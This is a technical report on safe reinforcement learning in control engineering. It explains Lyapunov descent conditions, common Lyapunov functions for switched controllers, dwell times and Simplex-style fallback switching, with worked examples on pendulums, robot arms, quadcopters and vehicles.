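# Lyapunov Safety Certificates and Switching to Safe Controllers in Reinforcement Learning

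## What safety, stability and a Lyapunov function mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by acting on it and observing the result. Several of its best-known successes, including backgammon and Go, came in simulators, where a mistake wastes only computing time. On a robot, a car or a chemical plant, a mistake can break the machine or injure someone. Control engineering offers two remedies. One is the Lyapunov function, a number that is computed from the system's condition and must fall at every step until the system reaches its target. The other is a trusted backup controller that takes over from the learner while there is still time to prevent harm. Researchers have built both into reinforcement learning, and the resulting guarantees differ considerably in what they cover.

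The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with the controller's input, determine what the system does next. For a pendulum, these are its angle and speed. The input is also called the action, and for a pendulum driven by a motor it is the motor's torque. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes by sampling from a distribution. After every step the learner receives a reward, a number that scores the step, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Control engineers more often minimise a cost, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. At the start the learner knows only roughly, or not at all, how actions change states, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot predict.

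Exploration can also cause a learner to do harm before it performs well, because its first policy is close to arbitrary and it finds out that an action is bad by taking it. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that exploratory actions can degrade a controller that already works, and that under many algorithms performance does not improve steadily. Even after learning has stopped, it may be impossible to establish that the final policy succeeds from every state. In their pendulum simulations, some unrestricted learners developed policies that tended to drive the speed towards infinity, and Perkins and Barto had to cap the speed in software, a limit that a physical machine does not have.

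Wear is a milder form of the same problem. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to walk from scratch in about an hour of its own experience. They designed it to withstand the substantial wear of exploration and to be easy to repair, with legs that a laboratory can reprint. This is sensible for a 1.2-kilogram robot with about $2,200 of parts, but it does not help with actions that irrevocably harm a robot's hardware, which concern Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

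### Four guarantees under one word

Researchers use "safe" for at least four different guarantees.

In the simplest sense of safety, the designer chooses a set S of permitted states, and a system that starts in S is guaranteed to stay in S at every later step. Control engineers call such a set forward invariant.

Another guarantee is that the state reaches a target set T and, from some moment on, never leaves it. This is close to what engineers mean by stability. A target state is stable if a system that starts near enough to it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, prove a reach-and-remain guarantee for a scheme that switches between a learned policy and a trusted one. They add that the scheme does not detect or prevent constraint violations along the way.

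A limit on expected total cost applies to the average over many runs. Each step has a cost c, for instance 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, and the policy must satisfy E[c(0) + c(1) + … + c(T)] ≤ d, where E denotes that average and T is now the last step of a run. Often a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives each later cost a smaller weight. A decision problem with a reward to maximise and a limit of this sort is a constrained Markov decision process. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit, a single run may cost more than d without breaching the limit.

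Finally, a designer can limit the probability of failure by requiring the state to stay in S for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ might be 0.05.

A system can have one of these properties without another. A drone that hovers forever in one corner stays inside the room but never reaches its landing pad. A drone that clips the wall, recovers and lands reaches its target and stays there, but leaves the permitted set on the way.

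Policies with the same expected cost can also have different probabilities of failure. Suppose that a run lasts 100 steps, that each step outside S costs 1, and that a run fails if it leaves S. Policy A leaves S in 1% of runs and spends 50 steps outside each time. Policy B leaves S in 50% of runs, for one step each time. Both have an expected cost of 0.5, so both meet a cost limit of 0.5, but only A meets a 5% limit on the probability of failure. If the designer lowers the cost limit to 0.1, A exceeds it while still meeting the limit on failure.

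Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) prove in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe states. Limiting that expected number to 0.05 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 5%. This is stricter than limiting the failure probability directly, since it also rules out policy A, whose failure probability was acceptable.

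Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this link to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. Directly constraining the probability of failure tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse, so they constrained an expected cost chosen so that limiting it also limits the probability of failure. Discounting weakens this guarantee because violations late in a run count for little. Their humanoid makes 50 decisions a second for ten seconds, which gives a run of 500 steps. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99, their formula bounds the failure probability for a run of that length only at about 30δ, unless the designer tightens the cost limit to compensate.

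The phrase "with high probability" can also mislead. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, the expected cost stays under its limit in every training episode. Because this bounds an average, failures can still be frequent if the limit is loose. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats safety in expectation as insufficient for collision avoidance, where one violation can be catastrophic.

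Guarantees also differ in when they start to apply. Wachi and colleagues separate methods that are safe only after learning has converged from methods that are also safe during training. Methods that limit cumulative cost are usually in the first group, and methods that constrain every step are typically in the second. Safety after convergence may come too late for a robot that learns on its own hardware.

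### Lyapunov functions and the descent condition

A ball rolling on a flat floor loses energy to friction until it stops. We can predict that it will stop without computing its path, because its energy only decreases and cannot decrease forever. A Lyapunov function generalises this argument to quantities that need not be physical energy. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory, a requirement called the descent condition.

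*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) gives a discrete-time descent condition in which V must drop at each step by an amount that depends on the distance from the target. The required drop matters because if V merely never rises, the system might stop short of the target, and proving convergence then takes a further argument.

Perkins and Barto require that from every state outside a target set T, each step either enters T or lowers V by at least a fixed amount Δ > 0. The system then enters T within V(s)/Δ steps, rounded up, from any starting state s, because that many drops would bring V to zero or below, and V is positive outside T. Until then, the same condition also keeps the system inside the set of states where V is at most V(s), which is called a level set of V. The condition covers only states outside T, so staying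 in T after entry needs a separate argument.

When random disturbances affect the system, it may be impossible to guarantee that V drops at every step. Perkins and Barto prove a weaker result for this case. If V has an upper bound, and at each step outside T there is at least some fixed positive probability that the system enters T or V drops by Δ, then the system eventually enters T with probability 1. There is no longer a fixed deadline for entering T, but the probability of still being outside shrinks exponentially with time.

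The definition of V so far assumes a fixed controller. When the actions have not yet been chosen, V is a control Lyapunov function if, from every state outside the target, at least one available action makes V decrease. A learner might still choose a different action, so Perkins and Barto restrict it to actions, or to given controllers, that all make V decrease.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a given controller brings the system to the target. It depends on both the controller and the system.

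### A worked example

Take a system with a single number x as its state and the rule

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + x(t)³ + u(t),

where u is the action and the target is x = 0. Let V = x². The linear term pulls the state towards zero and the cubic term pushes it away, weakly near zero and strongly further out.

With u = 0, the next state is x(0.5 + x²). It is closer to zero than x exactly when 0.5 + x² < 1, so V falls when |x| is below √0.5, about 0.707. Starting from 0.7, the state moves slowly at first, to 0.693 and 0.679, then faster, and is below 0.1 after nine steps. Starting from 0.75, it moves to 0.797, 0.905 and 1.192, and grows without limit. Starting from √0.5, it does not move, so V never rises and the state stays inside any set that contains it, but it never reaches the target.

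The fixed-drop theorem applies here too. Let the target set be |x| ≤ 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.7, every step lowers V by at least 0.007, and V starts at 0.49, so the theorem guarantees that the state enters the target set within 70 steps, though it actually takes nine. Lyapunov bounds are often loose because they are calculated as if every step lowered V by only the minimum amount.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the states that satisfy the constraints now from the smaller set of states that will keep satisfying them under the current policy. Suppose the constraint is |x| ≤ 0.8 and the policy is u = 0. Starting from 0.75, the state is still within the limit after one step, at 0.797, but exceeds it after the second. The state 0.75 therefore satisfies the constraint now but is not in the smaller set.

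Now let u range between −0.2 and 0.2. A sensible controller cancels 0.5x + x³ completely when |x| is at most about 0.329, and otherwise pushes towards zero with full force. For larger positive x, the next state is 0.5x + x³ − 0.2, and V falls as long as x³ < 0.5x + 0.2, which holds up to about x = 0.856. By symmetry, the same holds for negative x. From 0.75, where the state grows if u is 0, this controller takes the state to 0.597, then 0.311, then 0. From 0.9, full force still leaves the state at 0.979, and no policy within these limits can bring it back.

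A bad policy with the same limits does far worse than no control. If it always applies u = 0.2, the state climbs from 0.1 past 1 in eight steps, and V rises at each step. The system's region of attraction therefore ends at 0.707 under one controller and at 0.856 under another, while under this policy no start between zero and 0.856 leads to the target. A certificate computed for one controller thus does not carry over to the policy that replaces it. The limits on u also affect whether V is a control Lyapunov function. With unlimited u, V is a control Lyapunov function on the whole line, since u can always cancel the other terms, but with u between −0.2 and 0.2 this holds only for |x| below about 0.856.

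In practice, the region has to be estimated. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) fixes a policy and then searches for the largest level set of V in which the descent condition holds. In the example, this excludes none of the true region, because both that region and the level sets of x² are intervals around zero. In higher dimensions, the level sets of a quadratic V are ellipsoids, but the true region may have a different shape. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) gives an example in which a quadratic V certifies only part of the safe region, which limits where a learner may explore.

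### "Base" and "baseline"

The literature has no settled names for the trusted controller and the learned one, and readers can easily confuse them because "base policy" and "baseline policy" have opposite meanings in different papers. Malaniya and colleagues use "base policy" for the policy that reinforcement learning produced, which has no guarantee, and "fallback policy" for the trusted controller. Five months earlier, an overlapping group, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), used "baseline policy" in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* for the existing controller that already works. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), the "baseline" is a policy that meets the cost limit before learning starts. Perkins and Barto use "base-level controllers" for the ones that the designer supplies.

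In this report, a base controller is one of several given controllers that a learner switches among. The learned policy is trained by reinforcement learning and has no guarantee of its own. The fallback policy is the trusted controller that takes over when the learned policy is rejected. A known safe policy is any policy that a method assumes is safe before learning begins, whether it later serves as a fallback or only as a starting point.

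## Switching among controllers that share one Lyapunov function

Restricting a learner to base controllers that each stabilise the system does not in general make it safe, because switching among them can make the system unstable. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (x, y), and at each step controller A moves it to (2y, 0) while controller B moves it to (0, 2x). Either controller alone brings any state to zero in two steps. For example, A takes (1, 1) to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0). But if the two alternate, starting with B, the state (1, 0) goes to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and then (16, 0), growing fourfold every two steps.

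*Polynomial Norms* (2017) uses this pair to show that a switched system can be unstable even when each matrix is stable. The function x² + 5y² falls at every step that A takes, and 5x² + y² falls at every step that B takes, so each controller has a valid proof of stability. But A's proof covers only A's steps. When the controllers alternate, A's function rises from 1 to 20 when B acts and then falls only to 16 when A acts.

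A reinforcement learner has difficulty avoiding such sequences because it picks controllers at random when it explores and by estimated reward otherwise, and early in training its estimates are close to arbitrary. To address this, control engineers can either choose controllers that all lower the same Lyapunov function, so that the order of switching does not matter, or impose a dwell time, a minimum period for which each controller must stay active.

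### One function for every controller

*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) defines a common Lyapunov function as one that decreases under every controller in the set. If the 2s in the example were 0.9s, the squared length x² + y² would be a common Lyapunov function, since A would change it to 0.81y² and B would change it to 0.81x². Every sequence of As and Bs would then lead to the origin. With the 2s, no continuous common Lyapunov function exists. Applying B and then A moves the state from (1/4, 0) to (1, 0), so the function would have to be larger at (1/4, 0) than at (1, 0). For the same reason, it would have to be larger still at (1/16, 0) and keep increasing along a sequence of points approaching the origin, where it must equal zero.

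For linear systems, *Polynomial Norms* states a theorem that a finite set of matrices is stable under arbitrary switching exactly when a common Lyapunov function exists, so requiring one excludes no stable set. This function can always be a root of a polynomial, but it may be hard to find. A single stable linear system always has a quadratic Lyapunov function, which a computer finds easily, while a set of them may need a more complicated function. For one pair of two-by-two matrices, the computer search in *Polynomial Norms* failed with polynomials of degree 2 and 4 and succeeded with degree 6. *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems* (2015) proves that no fixed degree is always enough. A failed search for a quadratic function therefore does not show that the set is unstable. A closely related question, whether the fastest growth rate that any switching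 sequence can produce is at most 1, is undecidable even for two matrices, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

Testing switching patterns does not show whether a system is stable either. In *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, Morris (2025) constructs four 4×4 matrices for a continuous-time system in which every periodic switching pattern drives the state to zero exponentially fast, yet one pattern that never exactly repeats keeps it away from zero forever. The construction combines two copies of a two-dimensional system and runs one of them faster by an irrational factor. Each copy fails to converge only under one particular rhythm of switching, and no periodic pattern can match both rhythms. The state stays bounded, so the failure is mild, but a designer who tested every periodic pattern would wrongly conclude that the system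 always converges.

### Dwell times, and what they require

In the two-matrix example, a dwell time of two steps is enough because each controller brings the state to zero in two steps. More generally, each switch can raise the value of the relevant Lyapunov function by some factor, and the active controller then lowers it at each step. The dwell time has to be long enough for the total decrease to outweigh the increase.

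Calculating it normally requires full knowledge of the dynamics. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) shows how to calculate it while still learning the dynamics. The system has several modes, each with its own linear dynamics, random noise and quadratic cost. The algorithm decides how to control each mode and when to leave it, but the order of the modes is set externally, and the next mode is revealed only at each switch. The motivating example is a doctor who moves a patient through a series of treatments, choosing each one after seeing the response to the last.

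Their safety requirement is that the expected squared length of the state at each switch be at most α times its value at the previous switch, plus a constant multiple of the noise variance, where α is a number below 1 that the user picks. Suppose that the current mode's Lyapunov function is xᵀPx, where x is now the whole state vector. Let ρ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P, which measures how elongated the level sets are, and let χ be the same ratio for the next mode. If, apart from noise, the function shrinks by at least a fraction η per step, then a dwell time τ suffices when

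ρχ(1 − η)^τ ≤ α.

With ρ = χ = 4, η = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the system must stay in the mode for 16 steps. If both Lyapunov functions had spherical level sets, ρ and χ would equal 1 and four steps would be enough. The mismatch in shape between the functions can therefore cause much of the waiting time.

When the dynamics are unknown, Chekan and colleagues replace these quantities with estimates that allow for the remaining uncertainty. Until the algorithm has spent enough time in a mode, it uses a fallback policy there and calculates the dwell time from that policy's Lyapunov function. Afterwards it uses a controller learned from the data. This takes considerable prior knowledge:

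- a fallback policy that already stabilises each mode;
- an initial estimate of each mode's dynamics within a specified distance of the truth;
- the cost function of each mode, and bounds on the size of the dynamics and on the optimal cost.

In return, the state satisfies the safety requirement with high probability, and the expected regret (the extra cost compared with a benchmark strategy that knows the dynamics) grows no faster than M^(1/4) n^(3/4) + m, up to logarithmic factors. Here M is the number of modes, n the number of switches and m the number of "malignant" switches. A switch is malignant if the optimal future cost is higher in the new mode than in the old one from at least one state, and benign otherwise.

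When the modes differ in optimal cost, the malignant term prevents the bound from being sublinear in the total number of switches, n. Chekan and colleagues describe the dependence as sublinear, which would mean that the extra cost per switch shrinks towards zero. But within any M consecutive switches, the system must return to a mode it has already visited, and benign switches alone cannot take it back unless the modes along the way all have the same optimal cost. At least one switch in every M is therefore malignant, so the number of malignant switches, m, grows in proportion to n, and the malignant term eventually dominates the bound. The actual regret may be smaller, but the theorem does not show that it is.

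Methods in this line of work commonly need a stabilising policy at the outset. *Learn and Control while Switching* (2022), an earlier paper by Chekan and Langbort, also assumes one, and it assumes that switches are sufficiently far apart on average.

The two remedies can also work together. Sampling actions at random is a kind of switching, because each sample changes the system's equations of motion. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, use this view to extend a safety proof from smooth controllers to random policies. Their proof uses a function that measures how far a robot is from satisfying its constraints. It requires only that this function never rises, whichever action the policy samples, and that the time between samples does not shrink towards zero.

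### Perkins and Barto's two theorems

Perkins and Barto brought the common Lyapunov function into reinforcement learning. Control theorists had known since at least 1960 that different controls can decrease the same Lyapunov function, and that the choice among them can serve another aim, such as lowering a cost function. Perkins and Barto let a learner make that choice and assumed nothing about how it would choose.

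Their Theorem 1 is the fixed-drop result from the previous section, which guarantees that the system enters the target set T within V(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. For this guarantee to hold when a learner is in charge, every action available to it must either lead into T or lower V by at least Δ.

The proof relies only on the number of such drops V can take before it reaches zero. It does not depend on the learner's estimates, its exploration or even its learning algorithm, so the guarantee holds from the first trial.

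Theorem 2 is the probabilistic version, with separate probabilities for the learner's choices and the system's response. On each step, regardless of history, the learner must choose, with probability at least q, an action that has at least probability p of taking the system into T or lowering V by Δ. If V also never exceeds some number U outside T, the system eventually enters T with probability 1.

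To prove this, let n be U/Δ, rounded up. A run of n descents forces the system into T, by the argument for Theorem 1, and any n steps are all descents with probability at least (pq)ⁿ. We divide time into blocks of n steps. The probability that each of the first m blocks contains a step without a descent is at most (1 − (pq)ⁿ)^m, which tends to zero as m grows.

The guaranteed exponential decay can be extremely slow. One of Perkins and Barto's pendulum learners chooses among four controllers, two of which always lower V. At each step, it explores with probability 0.1 by picking one of the four at random, so exploration alone gives a 0.05 chance of lowering V. Suppose each descent lowers V by 0.1. Since V is at most 2 in this problem, the proof then requires 20 descents in a row, which have a probability of 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. With one-second steps, the resulting bound on the average time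 to reach the target is billions of times the age of the universe. By contrast, the longest training trial with this learner took 80.9 seconds.

Perkins and Barto set q to 0.1 for this learner, but that is the probability of exploring, not of exploring with a descending controller. They also use 0.1 for a robot arm on which only one of five controllers always descends, so exploration guarantees a descending controller with a probability of only 0.02. Their conclusion still holds because the theorem requires only that q be positive. Even with q at 0.1, the time bound would be thousands of times the age of the universe.

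Most of the weakness comes from letting V rise again between descents. *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000), the forerunner of the 2002 paper, compared three designs that differ on this point. The first forces V down at every step. The second forbids the learner to raise V and, on randomly chosen steps, switches to a trusted controller that lowers V. The third and loosest also switches at random but leaves the learner otherwise unrestricted. If V never rises, the 20 descents don't have to be consecutive, and with a 0.05 chance of descent per step they take at most 400 steps on average.

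### Controllers that always descend

To use Theorem 1, a designer needs a set of controllers that all lower the same function by at least a minimum amount. Perkins and Barto build such sets in two ways.

For the pendulum, they start from its mechanical energy. The pendulum has unit mass and length, gravity has unit strength, and the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, with a maximum torque of 0.225. It has to swing back and forth to build up energy. If θ is the angle from upright and ω the speed, the energy is

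E = 1 + cos θ + ω²/2.

The pendulum has E = 0 when it hangs at rest and E = 2 when it is balanced upright. If E is exactly 2 and the motor is off, the pendulum swings up and approaches the balanced position. The task is therefore to raise E to 2, so V = 2 − E is a natural Lyapunov function.

With torque u, the energy changes at the rate ωu, so pushing in the direction of motion always adds energy. But at certain angles the motor's torque exactly balances gravity, and a pendulum moving slowly near such an angle may stay there for a long time and gain almost no energy. Perkins and Barto's controllers halve the torque near these angles, which upsets the balance and keeps the pendulum accelerating. One of the two controllers normally pushes with full torque and the other with half. Each raises the energy by at least some fixed amount in every second of use, from any starting state, so Theorem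 1 applies to any way of switching between them. The energy also never exceeds 2, which limits the speed to 2 in the model's units, whereas some unrestricted learners needed a software cap of 6.

The method for the robot arm is more general. The simulated arm has three links and must reach a fully extended horizontal position. A trusted controller, A1, calculates the torques that cancel gravity and the forces between the links, then treats what remains as a simple linear system. Its design supplies a quadratic Lyapunov function V. Four other controllers might be useful to the learner but do not always lower V. One moves to the goal faster, one moves there more gently, and two move to folded positions away from the goal, where the arm is easier to swing.

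Perkins and Barto turn each of these into a descending controller with a rule that works for any controller C. The rule applies C when V is at least 0.1 and C makes V fall at a rate of at least 0.1. Otherwise, it applies A1. The resulting controller lowers V wherever the arm is, even if C on its own would never reach the goal. The designer needs only one controller with a known Lyapunov function and a model good enough to calculate how fast V changes under C. This is a form of fallback, but the rule checks for descent at every moment, whereas the methods in the next section switch only when the system is about to leave a region from which the fallback policy can recover.

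### What happened in the experiments

In the main pendulum experiments, four learners used the same algorithm with different sets of controllers. Each had 25 independent runs of 20,000 training trials, and a test trial without learning or exploration followed every training trial. The learner chose a controller once a second, and a trial ended after 900 steps if the pendulum had not reached the goal. Three of the learners, including both with at least one energy-raising controller, turned the motor off once the energy reached 2. The fourth had to reach the balanced position itself.

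| Controllers available | First 10 tests, mean | Longest test | Last 1,000 tests, mean | Last 1,000 training trials, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising controllers only | 25.4 s | 35.2 s | 21.0 s | 21.2 s |
| The same two, plus constant torque in either direction | 70.7 s | timed out | 19.8 s | 21.0 s |
| Constant torque only, with the motor off at E = 2 | 222 s | timed out | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
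| Constant torque and a balancing controller | 584 s | timed out | 18.7 s | 22.3 s |

The constrained learner performed well from the start. Its first ten test trials took about as long as the full-torque energy controller, which takes 24.83 seconds without any learning. The least constrained learner reached the goal in only half of its first ten test trials.

Safe controllers protect the system only if the learner has no unsafe alternative. The learner in the second row could use both energy-raising controllers, but it could also choose constant torque, and it still timed out in some tests. Repeatedly choosing constant torque in one direction can send the pendulum round a cycle that never reaches the target energy. During training, exploration eventually led the learner to use the energy-raising controllers, but there was no exploration in the tests.

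Perkins and Barto also tested learners on keeping a pendulum within about 30 degrees of upright despite random disturbances. The disturbances alone eventually bring the pendulum into that region under any controller, so every learner had the same guarantee of reaching it with probability 1. In the first 999-second test trial, however, a learner whose controllers all aimed for upright spent an average of 468 seconds outside the region, compared with 922 for a learner with constant torques. By the end the two were close, at 193 and 203 seconds.

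Perkins and Barto compared two learners on the arm, one restricted to descending controllers and one free to use the original versions. They measured a cost that combines distance from the goal with torque beyond what is needed to hold the arm still. Without disturbances, the worst test trial had a cost of 2,412 for the restricted learner and 244,510 for the free one, about a hundred times as much. With random disturbances, the worst costs were nearly the same, at 2,488 and 244,580. The free learner's joint speeds were still guaranteed to stay bounded, because all of the original controllers brake fast-moving joints. But this does not ensure that the arm reaches its goal, and some of the free learner's tests timed out.

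All these results come from simulations of systems with at most six state variables, and Perkins and Barto knew the equations of motion exactly. In that setting, the evidence for good early behaviour and mild worst cases is strong, because the theorems predict both and both appeared in the experiments.

### Why the constraint costs performance

The restricted learners ended up slightly worse. The final test time on the pendulum was 21.0 seconds with the strictest constraint and 18.7 with the loosest. On the arm without disturbances, the final test cost was 320 against 284. Both restricted learners still beat the trusted controller they started from, A1, which had a cost of 434 on its own.

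Perkins and Barto identify why the restricted learner takes longer to swing up the pendulum. Energy grows at the rate ωu, so it hardly grows when the pendulum is moving slowly, and the pendulum has to slow to a stop each time it changes direction. A faster strategy is to push against the motion near the end of a swing. This briefly removes energy but turns the pendulum around sooner, so it spends more of its time moving fast, when the motor can add energy quickly. The constraint forbids this because V would rise. The restricted learner could only approximate the strategy, by switching to the weaker controller near the turning points. The learner that did not have to turn the motor off at E = 2 could also save time by continuing to accelerate towards upright and braking at the end.

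Something similar probably happens on the arm. Folding the outer links makes the arm easier to swing, but it can also move the arm further from the goal, as measured by V. A designer picks V because it allows a proof, and the most efficient route to the target may increase V along the way.

The 2000 experiments showed the same pattern on a similar pendulum. The design with the unrestricted learner was by far the worst at first but the best in the final tests, where it beat the energy-based controller by about 6%. Perkins and colleagues suggested gradually raising the learner's share of control towards 100%, so that the restriction would eventually disappear. The trusted controller would still provide the guarantee on any one trial.

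The final tests exclude exploration, which favors the unrestricted learners. In the last 1,000 training trials, where exploration continued, the most restricted pendulum learner took 21.2 seconds and the least restricted took 22.3. On the arm without disturbances, the average cost over the last 100 rounds of training was 353 for the restricted learner and 442 for the unrestricted one. A random action does less harm when every available action is reasonable. The constraint improved performance during exploration in both comparisons, which matters for a machine that has to keep exploring while it works, perhaps because its parts wear or its load changes.

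### If the dynamics are known, why learn online?

Perkins and Barto admit that they had to know the system's dynamics to design controllers that all lower V. This is awkward because a designer who knows the dynamics can train the learner in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, so online learning is not strictly necessary. A common Lyapunov function still helps to determine whether the finished policy is safe, since it covers states that were not tested.

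In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) train a neural network in simulation to choose among 81 quadcopter controllers, then freeze its weights. The controllers differ in how strongly they react to errors in position, speed and heading. A single quadratic function V = zᵀPz, where z lists the 14 tracking errors, decreases under all 81 controllers when the reference path is smooth enough. A level set of V that fits inside the permitted errors is then forward invariant under any switching, with no minimum dwell time required. The guarantee covers only the tracking errors, and it assumes an exact model and motors that never reach their limits.

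When Tsai and colleagues spread the controllers' settings more widely, their search found no common quadratic Lyapunov function, even though each of the 81 new controllers was stable on its own. They note that this does not rule out other proofs, and a higher-degree polynomial might have worked.

Learning gave a small benefit. In 40 test scenarios with an exact model, the learned policy reduced the average hovering error from 13.3 to 10.9 millimetres (about 18%) compared with one fixed controller from the middle of the set. Tsai and colleagues picked that controller in advance and did not search all 81 for the best one, so a better fixed controller might close part of the gap. In a wind of 2 metres per second, the learned policy reached its destination on time in 82% of runs, while the fixed controller did so in every run.

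With an exact model, the learner that used the uncertified set was also safe in every test. When the sensors lagged by 60 milliseconds, a delay not covered by the proof or the model, the drone stayed within its physical safety limits in every run with the certified set but in only 2% of runs with the uncertified one. The experiment cannot show whether this difference came from the common Lyapunov function or from the more aggressive controllers in the uncertified set, since aggressive controllers generally tolerate delay badly. With a lag of 100 milliseconds, no policy kept the drone safe.

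Perkins and Barto had proposed dealing with such mismatches by using a robust control Lyapunov function, which works for a whole class of systems, such as drones with a range of masses. They conjectured that if a designer can find one, a learner could safely adapt online to whichever system in the class it is controlling. Online learning would then be useful again, because the designer would not know the exact dynamics beforehand. The designer would still need bounds on how far the real system can differ from the model, and a function V that falls for every system within those bounds.

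## Switching to a fallback controller before recovery becomes impossible

Requiring V to decrease at every step rules out some useful behaviour, such as the brief push against the motion that would bring Perkins and Barto's pendulum upright sooner. A looser restriction lets V rise as long as a trusted controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. The learner can then act freely in most states, and the trusted controller takes over only when recovery is about to become impossible.

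Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture and usually cite a 2001 article by Sha for it. It combines an unverified controller that performs well, here the learned policy, with a verified fallback policy and a verified rule that selects which of the two acts at each step. Nobody has to verify the learned policy, so it can be a neural network too large to analyse.

The switching rule relies on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the largest set R of safe states such that the fallback's action in any state in R leads to a state in R. One of the paper's examples, an artificial pancreas, shows why R is smaller than the set of states that are safe now. An insulin pump cannot remove insulin from the body, so the fallback can do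 no more than switch the pump off. A patient with normal blood sugar who has just received far too large a dose is still safe but already outside R.

Let f(s, a) be the state that follows s under action a, and let β(s) be the fallback's action in s. The switching rule applies the learned policy's action a if f(s, a) is in R, and applies β(s) otherwise. A system that starts in R never leaves it, by induction. Suppose the state s at step t is in R. If the rule applies a, the next state is f(s, a), which is in R. If it applies β(s), the next state is in R by the definition of R. Since R contains no unsafe state, the system stays safe.

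Like Perkins and Barto's Theorem 1, the proof assumes nothing about the learner, so safety holds from the first training step. It assumes that the system starts in R, that the one-step prediction is correct, and that the rule uses the true state. It proves that the system stays within the permitted set, but not that it reaches the target. R need not be the largest possible set, because the induction works for any set with the two properties.

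### A level set as the recoverable region

A Lyapunov function V supplies such a set. If a level set of V contains no unsafe state, and V never rises under the fallback from any state inside it, then the fallback keeps the system inside the level set and both properties hold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) points out that V need not be a full Lyapunov function for this purpose. It does not have to be zero at the target or strictly decrease, since the aim is to stay inside the set rather than to converge.

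In the running example, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + x(t)³ + u(t), let the fallback be u = 0 and the permitted set be |x| ≤ 0.8. With V = x², V does not rise under the fallback while |x| is at most √0.5, about 0.707, so R can be the level set V ≤ 0.5. At x = 0.6, the terms without u add up to 0.516. If the learned policy outputs u = 0.1, the next state would be 0.616, which is inside R, so the action is allowed under the rule. With u = 0.2, the next state would be 0.716, which is outside R, so the action is rejected.

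The refused action would have taken the state to 0.716, which is below the limit of 0.8, but under the fallback the state would then have drifted to 0.725, 0.744, 0.783 and 0.872. The accepted action raises V from 0.36 to 0.379, so Perkins and Barto's restriction would have forbidden it.

Braking is a more familiar example. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at rate b needs v²/(2b) to stop, so at 10 m/s and 5 m/s² it needs 10 metres. Suppose the learned policy's next action is to accelerate at 5 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. The vehicle would cover 1.025 metres and reach 10.5 m/s, then need another 11.025 metres to stop, so the rule should accept the action only if at least 12.05 metres are free. If an obstacle were 12 metres ahead, the vehicle could brake now and stop with 2 metres to spare, but if it accelerated first, it would hit the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s. Holding its speed for 0.1 seconds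 before braking would be acceptable, because it would stop within 11 metres.

A designer can also avoid predicting the effect of each action. Phan and colleagues describe a rule that shrinks R by the furthest the state could move in one step and switches to the fallback whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. This rule is easier to compute but more cautious. At 12 metres, the fallback would brake even if the learned policy chose to hold the current speed, because some other action would have been dangerous.

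### Switching back

In the original Simplex architecture, the fallback kept control until someone re-enabled the other controller by hand. A learner that permanently loses control after one mistake cannot learn much, so later designs return control to the learner automatically. This is safe at any step, by the induction argument, because the rule still tests every proposed action.

However, handing control back to the learned policy as soon as possible leads to rapid switching. Suppose the learned policy in the running example always proposes u = 0.1, starting from 0.6. The rule accepts three times, until the state is 0.685, refuses twice, accepts once, refuses once, accepts twice and refuses again. Control switches five times in ten steps. On a machine, this wears out the actuators, and in some applications the abrupt changes in output are themselves harmful. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues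 (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, cite a pacemaker whose two controllers set heart rates of 65 and 120 beats per minute, so a sudden switch can make the patient dizzy.

The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning to the learned policy stricter than the condition for switching to the fallback. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over when the rover would otherwise come within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, a distance that covers braking, a safety gap and sensor error. The learned policy regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which ensures that the fallback will not be needed in the next four steps. For the artificial pancreas, they instead simulate the learned policy for some time ahead and return control to it if it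 would not trigger the fallback again.

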